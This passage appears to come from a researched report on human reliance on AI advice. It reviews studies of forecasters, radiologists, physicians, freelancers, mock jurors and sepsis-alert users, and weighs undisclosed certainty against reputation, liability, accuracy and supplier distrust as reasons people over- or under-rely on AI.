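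Employees there decided how many of each product to send to each store. Half of their decisions came with advice from a simple model, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales, and the other half with advice from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales as well as promotions and holidays, and was much harder to understand. When employees saw the decision as highly uncertain, they accepted the machine-learning model's advice more often and got better results. Where the two models performed about equally well, overruling the simple one led to more empty shelves and lower revenue.

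The researchers then held 31 interviews with 14 employees. When the simple model gave a surprising recommendation, employees made up an explanation for it. For example, an employee might decide that a rainy week had lowered the average, and send extra stock. DeStefano and colleagues call this overconfident troubleshooting, because employees believed they understood the process better than they did. A theory about next week's sales, unlike a doubt about a circle on a lung scan, cannot be checked before the goods leave the warehouse.

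The opaque model and the clear one differed in more than how understandable they were. Employees knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the opaque machine-learning model, and this reassured them. That model also took account of promotions, which the simple average ignored, so preferring it may have been sensible. The study still casts doubt on the idea that people always rely too little on a model that doesn't give its reasons. It did not test the effect of leaving out certainty, because the models did not differ in whether they reported it.

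### The appeal of being exactly right

Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, offer a different explanation for why people override good forecasts. They argue that the same increase in error bothers people more when the forecast is close to perfect. For example, an increase from 0 to 2 feels worse than an increase from 10 to 12. People therefore prefer a method that might be exactly right, even if it is less accurate on average.

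Suppose a manager's sales forecasts are exactly right half the time and wrong by 12 coats the other half, while the software's are always wrong by 4. If people's dissatisfaction grows with the square root of the error, the manager's forecasts come out ahead:

| | Manager | Software |
|---|---|---|
| **Average error** | 6 coats | 4 coats |
| **Average dissatisfaction (square root of error)** | 1.73 | 2.00 |

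If each surplus or missing coat costs €10, preferring the manager costs an average of €20 per forecast. This preference would make sense only if near-perfect forecasts earned a special reward, as in a forecasting contest.

If this explanation is right, people should also avoid algorithms most when outcomes are hardest to predict. As a task becomes less predictable, both people and the best possible algorithm have less chance of a near-perfect answer, but many people believe their own forecasts could still be perfect. In nine studies with 4,820 participants, Dietvorst and Bharti found that people were less likely to use the best possible algorithm on less predictable tasks. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where they did the work, this held even when participants recognised that the algorithm was better on average.

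The studies address certainty more directly than the field research does, but they varied how predictable the task was, not whether the algorithm disclosed its confidence. In some, participants choosing between two models with the same average performance preferred the one more likely to give a perfect forecast. Information about errors did not remove this preference and could even strengthen it. A manager who sees a forecast of "70 to 130 coats" learns that an exact answer is unlikely and may decide that their own guess has a better chance. Forecast ranges like those in the nurse-scheduling prototype could therefore reduce reliance on a good system, although these studies did not test that.

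Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, supports the basic idea with 16 studies in which people tended to predict the most likely outcome instead of the average. One of the paper's examples is a random number generator that produces whole numbers from 0 to 5, with an average of 3.2 and a most common result of 5. A forecast of 3.2 minimizes squared error but can never be exactly right, whereas 5 is right more often than any other number. A manager told to expect sales of 3.2 spare parts might reasonably wonder what the figure means. Stating whether it is an average or the most likely result would be a simple system-level disclosure. The participants were members of the public, however, so applying the finding to experienced managers is still an assumption.

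Other experiments suggest that the reluctance has limits. In *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, participants learned the size of the AI system's past errors, and their aversion to it disappeared as those errors became smaller. This tests system-level disclosure, but the reported result concerns the size of the errors, not the effect of hiding them. *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use* followed 401 people who made financial predictions for 18 days. They used inaccurate advice less when it came from an algorithm than from a human, but this difference was largest at the start and then faded. A manager's first few weeks with a system may therefore matter more than the system's average record.

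### Exact figures taken as certain

People can also make the opposite mistake and treat a forecast as a fact. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (2026) describes a study of two regional planning organisations in the western United States, which the researchers call Ocean and Mountain. Both used UrbanSim, software that simulates how housing, traffic and land prices will change over 20 years. It gives results for individual plots of land and presents speculative scenarios with the same polish as more reliable predictions. The researchers conducted 110 interviews and observed the planners and modellers for more than 72 hours.

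Ocean's planners showed the public detailed 3D images and spoke of what "will happen". Their audiences became so absorbed in the images that they stopped distinguishing the model from the real future, and no longer saw why they needed planners to interpret the model. Mountain's planners used ordinary charts, left out much of the detail and combined the software with other tools. Their audiences continued to treat the results as possibilities and to ask for the planners' advice.

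The researchers call Ocean's problem artificial certainty. A precise forecast is not necessarily accurate, and one for a single plot 20 years ahead is likely to be much less reliable than one for a whole region. Urbanside's radiologists could tell from experience that a bone age in years and months was too exact, but Ocean's audiences had no such experience and would have to wait 20 years to find out whether the forecast was right.

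Mountain's approach also communicated uncertainty without giving a probability. But the two organisations differed in how they involved the public as well as in what they displayed, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the display. It also compared how people understood the forecasts and how much authority the planners kept, but not the quality of the plans. One drawback of leaving out detail is that planners gain more control over what the public sees. A deliberately vague chart also doesn't tell residents how likely a new road is to reduce traffic, and neither does a misleadingly exact one.

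## Do experts and novices respond differently?

When an AI system doesn't disclose its certainty, experts and novices tend to make opposite mistakes. Experts can check the system's output against their own knowledge, but they may dismiss advice that is better than their own judgement. Novices have more to gain from good advice, but they are less able to recognise bad advice and may accept it.

Suppose a tool is right in 80% of yes-or-no cases. In half the cases it is right 95% of the time, and in the other half 65% of the time, but it does not show which half a case belongs to. Working alone, a trainee is right 70% of the time in both halves, and an expert 85% of the time.

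| | Trainee | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| **Decides alone** | 70% | 85% |
| **Follows every output** | 80% | 80% |
| **Follows only the more reliable half** | 82.5% | 90% |

If the trainee and the expert must each treat all outputs alike, the trainee should follow every one and the expert should ignore them all. The trainee then relies too much on the less reliable half of the outputs, and the expert relies too little on the more reliable half. Confidence information that distinguished the two halves would add 2.5 points to the trainee's accuracy and 5 to the expert's, so in this example the expert loses more without it.

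Experts can check individual AI outputs, as Urbanside's chest radiologists did, but novices find this harder. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is hard to verify, and that junior trainees and non-specialists agree more often with wrong outputs.

### One explanation for experts, another for trainees

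In the AI-DEC study (2024), Lee and colleagues gave workers a deck of cards to design the explanations they wanted from AI. The cards covered an explanation's content, form and timing, and whether the user can reply. One radiologist made two designs because he thought needs varied with expertise even within his own team.

| | For experts | For trainees |
|---|---|---|
| **Content** | Alternative possibilities, metrics, rankings | Causes, metrics, examples |
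| **Form** | A list | Lists, diagrams and everyday language |
| **Timing** | On request | After every output |
| **Direction** | One-way | Two-way, with room for questions |

The expert version was meant as a second check, to help a radiologist rule out other possibilities quickly. The trainee version was a teaching tool that let the user investigate how the system had reached its result. Both included metrics such as the model's precision, so the radiologist evidently thought trainees could use performance figures too. For trainees, he mostly added the reasons behind the system's result.

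The participants were the same 16 workers whose interviews Lee and colleagues analysed separately, so these designs are not independent evidence of what professionals want. The radiologist was also guessing what trainees need. A banker who had recently started her job asked for examples of how more senior colleagues had handled similar cases, which the radiologist had left out. She found it uncomfortable to ask her manager every time she wanted to check something.

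The study did not test whether either version improved decisions, and both carry a risk. Explanations on request help experts only if they know when to ask, and a wrong output may look ordinary. Explanations after every output give trainees more chances to learn, but also to pick up a convincing mistake.

### Who gains most from good advice?

*The Expertise Paradox* compared four neuroradiologists (specialists in brain and spine imaging), four radiology residents and four residents in neurology or neurosurgery. For each of 40 difficult brain MRI scans, readers described the main finding in writing and listed three possible diagnoses. The language model GPT-4.1 then suggested diagnoses based on that description, and readers could revise their list.

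The more experienced readers gained less, although they received better advice. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers but experts not so much*, the three models in the study were right in 78.8% to 83.8% of cases using neuroradiologists' descriptions. Using radiology residents' descriptions, the lowest accuracy was about 71%.

A tool's accuracy can therefore depend on who uses it. If a hospital tested such a system with neuroradiologists, the published accuracy figure would be too high for a resident who writes vaguer descriptions. The resident might not realise that a description was vague or that it had made the advice worse. Novices would need performance figures from tests with other novices.

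Experts had less room to improve, so a small gain does not prove that they discounted the advice. Someone who is right in 90% of cases can gain at most 10 percentage points. *LLM support in brain MRI shows an expertise paradox*, a report on the same experiment, provides more direct evidence of under-reliance. Some readers rejected correct suggestions, while fewer gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong one. In a case AuntMinnie described, the model correctly identified a type of brain tumour from a neuroradiologist's description, yet neither of two readers benefited. These findings show that readers sometimes failed to use good advice, but they do not show that experts did so more often than novices.

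An older experiment with chest x-rays found a similar difference in gains. Morton reports in *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* that doctors in internal and emergency medicine became significantly more accurate when AI marked its findings on the image. Radiologists improved slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. They also became more confident, which is useful only if the added confidence was justified.

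### Who accepts bad advice?

Bad advice can mislead even very experienced radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using standard categories and saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

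| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did almost equally well when the suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists gave more than twice as many correct ratings as the inexperienced ones, but still got most cases wrong. The study compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it does not show how much the right ones helped. Wrong suggestions may mislead radiologists less in practice, because the researchers first encouraged participants to trust the system and then made 30% of its suggestions wrong.

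Written reasons can make bad advice more persuasive. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a 2026 study by Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital, in which ten readers assessed 100 cases with chest images using diagnoses and reasons from language models. When the model gave better reasons, readers were less likely to reject a correct diagnosis but also more likely to accept a wrong one.

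For example, a model wrongly diagnosed a chest wall mass as synovial sarcoma, a type of cancer. The researchers scored its reasoning 4 out of 5, and four of the five readers accepted the diagnosis. In another case, a model correctly identified a fungal infection, and its reasoning scored 5. Three of five readers had started with the wrong diagnosis, and all five ended with the right one. Without other information, a reader would have had difficulty telling the two cases apart.

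Expertise was associated with lower odds of accepting a wrong suggestion (odds ratio 0.54), which would reduce a 50% chance to about 35%. Better reasoning was associated with higher odds (odds ratio 1.71), which would increase a 50% chance to about 63%.

DHInsights reports a similar pattern in a study of skin diagnosis. When the AI was wrong, its explanation often made participants more confident in the wrong answer, even when the researchers had deliberately made it a poor explanation. Trained clinicians were much more resistant than people without clinical knowledge when the explanation did not match their own judgement. Clinicians who have not yet formed an opinion may lack this resistance.

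### Doctors who did not learn from the evidence

Expertise might also help people notice over time that a system is unreliable. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave physicians the chance to notice this in two experiments. The first had 105 participants with an average of 13 years of professional experience, and the second had 118 with an average of nearly 11 years.

The physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug, then immediately learned whether that patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well in both groups.

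In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whether they were labelled "high" or "low". The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "high" patients but only 56% of the "low" ones. Treating all 30 "low" patients would have produced six or seven more recoveries on average. The physicians later rated the drug's effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100, giving it 69.5 for the "high" group and 51 for the "low" group. The correct rating was 50 for both.

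In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the physicians should have rated its effectiveness at zero for all patients. They rated it at 67.6 for "high" patients and 47.2 for "low" ones.

The physicians' own choices may have made the labels look accurate. They gave the useless drug to 78% of the "high" patients and 37% of the "low" ones, so a typical physician would have seen about 16 treated patients recover in the "high" group and only eight in the "low" group. A physician who counted recoveries would conclude that the drug worked better in the "high" group. Comparing recovery rates with and without the drug would show no effect in either group, but the physicians had little evidence for that comparison because they left very few "high" patients untreated, only about three of the 30 in the first experiment.

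Vinas and colleagues had previously found the same pattern among members of the public. That study did not present the labels as coming from AI, and neither of the new experiments included a lay group, so the new experiments do not measure exactly how much doctors and lay people differ. The invented disease also took away the physicians' main advantage, their medical knowledge. Medical training did not protect them when they could judge the AI only by its results, but they may do better with a disease they know.

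The participants received no information about how the AI system worked or whether anyone had validated it. Vinas and colleagues think the participants probably assumed it had already passed its tests, and that an "experimental" label would have made them take the recoveries more seriously. The experiments did not test this, but they do show that people who know nothing about a system's limits do not always become cautious, since these physicians largely accepted the AI's labels.

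Following the labels may have been sensible at first, because the physicians had nothing else to base their decisions on, but it became harder to justify as the results accumulated. In the first experiment, the physicians rated the AI system's reliability at an average of 3.65 out of 5. Those who rated it higher did not follow its labels more closely, so the ratings were a poor guide to how much they relied on it.

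### Expertise, familiarity with AI and self-confidence

A professional's years of experience are a poor guide to how they will use AI. Senior and junior radiologists at Urbanside used their tools in similar ways. *Heterogeneity and Predictors of the Effects of AI Assistance on Radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) found that experience did not reliably predict which radiologists would benefit from AI help with chest x-rays.

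This does not necessarily contradict the mammogram experiment, which measured how people responded to wrong advice. A tool's overall benefit depends on its effects both when it is right and when it is wrong. Suppose a tool is right 80% of the time. A novice gains 10 percentage points of accuracy when it is right and loses 30 when it is wrong, while an expert gains 4 and loses 6. Both end up 2 points more accurate on average, although the novice is far more vulnerable to the tool's errors.

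Specialists can also respond to an explanation much as other doctors do. A 2024 study described by the Radiological Society of North America compared "local" explanations, which pointed to the part of an x-ray behind the AI's diagnosis, with "global" ones, which showed similar images from previous cases. Radiologists and non-radiologists both tended to trust the AI sooner with local explanations, whether or not the AI was right. When its advice was correct, average accuracy was 92.8% with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones, compared with 23.6% and 26.1% when its advice was incorrect.

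Studies often use "experience" to cover three characteristics: domain expertise (the ability to judge the case), familiarity with AI (knowledge of how such systems work and fail) and self-confidence (how sure people are of their own answer). For example, a surgeon with 30 years of practice may never have used AI and may be unsure about a rare disease, while a recent graduate who knows a lot about AI may feel certain despite having little clinical knowledge.

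A recruitment director in the AI-DEC study wanted explanations to depend on the user's familiarity with the system, so he designed detailed ones for its introduction and simpler ones for later use. An expert who is new to a tool might therefore need as much information about its limits as a trainee does, even if they need less help with the case.

Familiarity with AI does not always prevent people from following its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted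 errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% in the group whose recommendations included errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other. These averages include the three cases without inserted errors, so the harm was probably greater in the cases with them.

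The trial used GPT-4o, which is now an old model, but this matters little because the researchers chose the errors themselves. A more important limitation is that all the physicians had taken the course. The trial shows that the course did not fully protect them, but not whether they would have done worse without it.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. Studies that gave people training on AI tools, explanations and uncertainty reported better diagnoses and more appropriate reliance, particularly among novices. Training on a specific tool may be more useful than a general course because it can cover that tool's known weaknesses.

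In Song and colleagues' study, self-confident readers were less likely to accept wrong suggestions, but the association was weaker than for expertise (an odds ratio of 0.80, compared with 0.54). Resisting wrong advice does not by itself show good judgement, because someone who never changes their mind will also ignore correct advice. The evidence for expertise is stronger because expertise was also associated with better use of the advice overall.

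The model's own confidence was also associated with better use of its advice, but less strongly among experts. Experts may depend less on the model's certainty because they have other ways to judge its answer. This does not show that displaying confidence would improve decisions, since a model may give better advice when it is more confident.

### The same doctors can make both errors

Experts can rely on AI too much as well as too little, so they don't differ from novices simply by relying on it less. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, found both errors among 46 physicians working in dermatology. Only three were still in specialist training, and 20 had at least ten years of experience after completing it.

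The physicians used CORA, a system that searches medical guidelines and a textbook to answer questions and cites passages from them. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and kept or changed their own. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% on their first answers to 82.6% on their final ones.

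In 171 cases, the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right. The physicians switched to the correct answer in 110 of these (64.3%). In another 48 cases, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, and the physicians kept their answer in 31 of them (64.6%). They therefore under-relied on CORA 61 times and over-relied on it 17 times. The two error rates were almost equal, but under-reliance was more common because CORA was usually right.

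The sources had a strong influence on which error the physicians made.

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| **Switched to CORA's correct answer** | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| **Kept their own correct answer when CORA was wrong** | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians who saw no support for CORA's answer were good at resisting its mistakes but rejected most of its correct advice. Those who saw support used more of the correct advice but usually accepted the mistakes too. Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the evidence that proves the answer.

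Experts' ability to check an output depends on what they check it against. Urbanside's chest radiologists compared the tool's circles with the original scan, which did not come from the tool. CORA selected the passages that the physicians used to judge it, and the researchers had asked them not to consult anything else. In ordinary practice, a dermatologist could look up another source or examine the patient again.

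The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not control which sources seemed supportive. Physicians rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have found a passage convincing because they already agreed with the answer. A stronger test would randomly pair right and wrong answers with good, irrelevant or missing sources.

The wider research that Strong and colleagues reviewed also shows both over-reliance and under-reliance. In some studies, clinicians accepted incorrect recommendations, while in others they dismissed alerts or were reluctant to use the system. In some, trust fell sharply after clinicians saw an error, even though the system was still performing as well as expected.

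Several studies in the review suggest that less experienced clinicians gain more from AI, but Strong and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they noticed the pattern after the fact and the studies defined expertise differently. Only 57 of the 140 studies measured trust directly. Of these, 41 used participants' own reports, 17 observed behaviour and six used measures of calibration, such as how often trust was appropriate (some studies used more than one method). An expert's low trust rating may reflect excessive caution or an accurate view of a poor tool, and researchers cannot tell which from the rating alone.

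## Do liability, reputation and poor accuracy explain the hesitation better?

Professionals may hesitate to follow AI advice for reasons other than not knowing how certain it is. Colleagues may think less of someone who relies on software, a patient may sue, alerts may interrupt urgent work, or the system may perform badly. One way to separate these reasons from undisclosed certainty is to check whether professionals would still hesitate if they knew how likely each output was to be right.

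The interviews by Yu, Talwalkar and colleagues cover most of these rival explanations. The researchers sort people's reasons for adopting or avoiding AI into four factors: their own background, their view of the model, the consequences they might face, and the effects on others, such as patients, clients and employers. Missing information about certainty mainly affects people's view of the model, and it can lead them to either adopt or avoid AI. The researchers warn that people may expect too much of a model when its limits are unclear.

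Other concerns were about personal consequences. One interviewee in medicine mentioned "the reputational risk of being wrong". Another did not want a system's instructions "unless they're going to take the liability away". Interviewees were also unsure whether the developer, the hospital or the doctor would answer for a mistake. A confidence score would not resolve this legal uncertainty.

Yu and colleagues found that journalists, lawyers and public-sector workers often used software that searches and organises documents, but clinicians seldom did. A public-sector interviewee explained that a wrong spreadsheet formula from an AI tool is easy to spot because it doesn't work. An error in a summary of a patient's history may go unnoticed, and it may lead to a lawsuit. Hidden errors and fear of liability would each explain why clinicians hold back, so the interviews cannot separate their effects.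 Five of the 16 interviewees were mainly researchers who had worked closely with practitioners.

### The fear of looking unsure

An experiment can separate the effect of reputation from that of missing certainty by changing who sees a person's use of AI while keeping the information about the AI the same. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026) reports such an experiment with 450 US freelancers on Upwork, an online labour platform. Each worker sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as "bear" or "bicycle". For each image, they chose a category, saw the AI's recommendation and could switch if the two differed. All of them knew the AI was right 85% of the time.

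The job paid $10, and 30% of workers would get an offer to repeat it for $20. An HR specialist scored the workers to help decide who got the offers. For a third of the workers, the specialist saw only how many final answers were correct. For the rest, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Almog told everyone that the specialist would judge only how accurate each worker was likely to be in another session with the same AI.

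| | AI use hidden | AI use visible |
|---|---|---|
| **Switched to the AI's answer (all images)** | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| **Switched when the AI disagreed** | 64% | 56% |
| **Final accuracy** | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers whose AI use was visible did not make up for the loss elsewhere. They spent about two seconds longer on each first answer, but those answers were no more accurate. They also became no better at choosing which recommendations to reject. When Almog randomly cancelled 14% of the switches in the hidden group's results, that group's benefit from AI fell to almost exactly that of the visible group.

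Almog's model of the decision shows why disclosure might not solve this problem. A worker switches when:

p < κ − λ

Here p is the worker's confidence in their own answer, κ is the chance that the AI is right, and λ is the penalty the worker expects for relying on AI, measured in percentage points of accuracy. If κ is 85% and λ is 10 points, a worker who is 80% sure keeps their own answer, even though the AI's answer is more likely to be right. Telling workers how accurate the AI is informs them about κ but does not change λ.

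To find out what workers feared, Almog let them choose one strength for the public feedback on their profile: effort, skill or confidence in their own judgement. Confidence in their judgement was chosen by 11.9% of the hidden group and 25.8% of the visible group, who expected the feedback to mention their level of AI use. Effort was still the most popular choice. Almog had also reminded the visible group that heavy AI use might worry employers, which may have increased the difference.

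The fear was realistic. When 93 of the returning workers rated other workers' profiles, they lowered their ratings about as much for three extra switches to the AI's answer as for one wrong answer, even though their pay depended only on picking accurate partners. Reassuring the HR specialist that the workers had good track records did not help either. Some workers said this raised expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI.

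Concern about reputation competes with missing certainty as an explanation, since it reduced reliance among people who knew the AI's average accuracy. But it explains only part of the under-reliance. Workers whose AI use was hidden averaged 79.1%, though they could have scored about 85% by accepting every recommendation. They did not know how confident the AI was about each image, and they may have overestimated the accuracy of their own answers.

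A stronger test would vary both whether others can see that someone used AI and whether the AI's confidence is displayed. If people whose AI use was visible relied on it as much as the others did once everyone could see its confidence, that would suggest that people need certainty partly to justify their choice to others. If the gap stayed the same, reputation would be a separate cause of the hesitation. Running the test with doctors would also be useful, because they have more at stake than freelancers labelling images. Almog cites a study in which physicians thought that colleagues who relied on generative AI had weaker clinical skills.

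### How jurors judge a doctor who overrules AI

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that doctors often face a greater legal risk when they overrule AI than when they follow it, although fear of a lawsuit could make them reject its advice. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public read about two radiologists who had each missed an abnormality, and decided whether each was liable. In one case the abnormality was a brain bleed, and the verdict depended heavily on what the AI had found.

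| What jurors learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| **No AI was involved** | Just over 56% |
| **The AI also missed the bleed** | 50% |
| **The AI also missed it, and jurors knew its error rate** | About 33% |
| **The AI found the bleed** | Nearly 75% |

The error rate in the third row was the false omission rate, the share of the AI's negative results that are wrong. Brown University reports that information about errors also made jurors more sympathetic to radiologists who had disagreed with the AI. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suspects that without this information people assume AI "gets everything perfect".

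These figures give radiologists a reason to avoid having the tool. If the AI had flagged more than about a quarter of the bleeds that a radiologist still missed, the radiologist would lose a larger share of the lawsuits than without AI. (At one quarter, the weighted average of the 75% and 50% rates is about 56%.) The tool might still reduce the total number of lawsuits by helping the radiologist miss fewer bleeds. But once the tool is in use, the same figures give radiologists a reason to follow its flags, so they explain over-reliance better than overrides.

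A radiologist's workflow also affects how jurors judge a missed diagnosis. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Bernstein's team presented the brain-bleed case to 282 mock jurors. The AI had correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist saw no bleed, and the patient suffered permanent brain damage. Jurors sided with the patient 74.7% of the time when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result visible, and 52.9% of the time when the radiologist had read it first without AI and then again with it. The extra reading takes time, but it may show jurors that the radiologist formed an independent opinion.

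The differences were smaller when the AI gave treatment advice. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians about a cancer patient harmed by her chemotherapy. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, whereas US courts leave the verdict to lay jurors. The AI recommended a standard or nonstandard dose, which the doctor accepted or rejected. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7.

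| Dose the patient received | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard, as the AI advised** | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| **Standard, against the AI's advice** | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| **Nonstandard, as the AI advised** | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| **Nonstandard, against the AI's advice** | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In every group, the same dose received a higher average rating when the AI had recommended it, although some of the differences could be due to chance. Participants judged rejecting standard advice less reasonable than accepting it, but judged accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice about equally reasonable. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law is not necessarily a barrier to using AI. Their US results match those in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), which tested the same scenario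 on 2,000 adults.

The experiments measured how people judged doctors after reading a short description online. A jury that has heard experts argue for days might judge them differently. The experiments also didn't measure what doctors themselves believe or do. Doctors may still reject AI advice because they wrongly expect the law to punish them for following it.

Disclosure could protect these doctors from liability or expose them to it. If only one flag in six is correct, a radiologist who dismissed a flag can cite that figure in their defence. But if the screen showed 97% confidence in a bleed, dismissing the flag would probably look reckless. If the developer has published a warning that the software misses bleeds on thickly sliced scans, a radiologist who trusted its all-clear on such a scan would also find it hard to claim they didn't know the risk. The juror experiments tested error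 rates for the system as a whole, so the effect of showing jurors a confidence figure for one scan is still unknown.

Researchers could test whether liability or missing certainty explains the hesitation by promising some clinicians legal protection, showing others the system's confidence, and giving the rest both or neither. If protection alone removed the hesitation, liability would be the better explanation. If protection reduced it only when the system's confidence was hidden, liability and missing certainty would be causing it in combination.

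### Sepsis alerts that were usually wrong

Sometimes people ignore a system because it is inaccurate. The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals used, is a well-documented case of poor accuracy. It calculated a patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes from hospital records. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's AUC was 0.63, much lower than its developer had reported.

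At the alert threshold in the study, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which only 843, or about one in eight, involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to many of the flagged patients with sepsis. The model identified just 183 who had not received them in time, or about one for every 38 flagged stays.

A busy doctor could reasonably give such an alert little weight, especially after examining the patient. But ignoring every alert was not necessarily right, because sepsis is deadly and a quick look might have helped some of those 183 patients. Adding a confidence figure would not have solved the model's problems, since its risk estimates were poorly calibrated and an accurate figure of about 12% would have confirmed the doctors' doubts.

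Hospitals would still have found accurate information about the model's performance useful. Without it, staff had to discover the problem through the alerts themselves. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said they were getting too many. The paper also notes that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are overstretched.

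Workload is a separate explanation from accuracy. *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* (Owoyemi, Okpara and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with five resident doctors and five nurses who used the system's first version at a Chicago hospital. They dismissed alerts that contradicted their own assessment. They also dismissed alerts that interrupted urgent care or concerned patients whom colleagues were already evaluating for sepsis. An alert about a patient already being evaluated would be redundant however certain the system was.

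The interviewees also complained that the alerts did not show what had triggered them, which made it harder for nurses to discuss the alerts with doctors. All five people who saw alerts once a day or less viewed the system positively, compared with one of the five who saw them more often. Ten people are too few to show that frequent alerts caused the difference.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed the first version at every site. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the original.

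The new version still produces many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that began within the next 12 hours. If each alert took two minutes to check, they would spend 42 to 70 minutes per case.

The score is also hard to interpret without local information. Catching 60% of cases required a threshold of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a doctor who moved between them could easily misread a score of 25. The model also cannot make reliable predictions in the first hour without a blood count, and at the University of Michigan 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria before it could. A doctor who does not know this may be reassured when there is no alert.

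The switch to the new version offers a way to test how much accuracy matters. At the four sites, the new model replaced the old one as the source of the alerts. If clinicians dismissed fewer alerts afterwards without hearing about the improvement, better accuracy alone would have reduced their hesitation. If dismissals fell only at hospitals that published the new results, clinicians would also have needed to know about the improvement. Wong and colleagues measured the model's accuracy but not how clinicians responded to it.

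### Distrust of the company behind the system

People can also distrust the supplier of an AI system. In *Is accuracy enough?*, Dunker, Bergsjø and colleagues (2026) surveyed 64 staff and 129 patients in Norwegian clinical neurophysiology, which measures the electrical activity of nerves, muscles and the brain. Only 8% of staff and 11% of patients trusted commercial suppliers to store and use their health data securely, lawfully and ethically when training AI. For public healthcare providers, the figures were 78% and 86%.

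This question was about handling data, not predictive accuracy. Someone may believe a company's software is right 95% of the time and still not want the company to have patients' records. Disclosing the software's confidence or improving its accuracy would not address that objection.

Other answers may reflect a lack of evidence about performance. Among staff, 61% said they would trust a system more if it was trained on Norwegian data. This could reflect national loyalty or a sensible guess that such a system would work better on Norwegian patients. Giving staff test results from their own hospital would help distinguish these explanations. If they still preferred the Norwegian system to a foreign one with equally good local results, missing information about performance would not explain the preference.

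Staff worried more about responsibility than accuracy. When asked about possible problems with AI, 70% chose responsibility when something goes wrong and 52% chose extra work, such as dealing with false positives. Only 25% expected more diagnostic errors.

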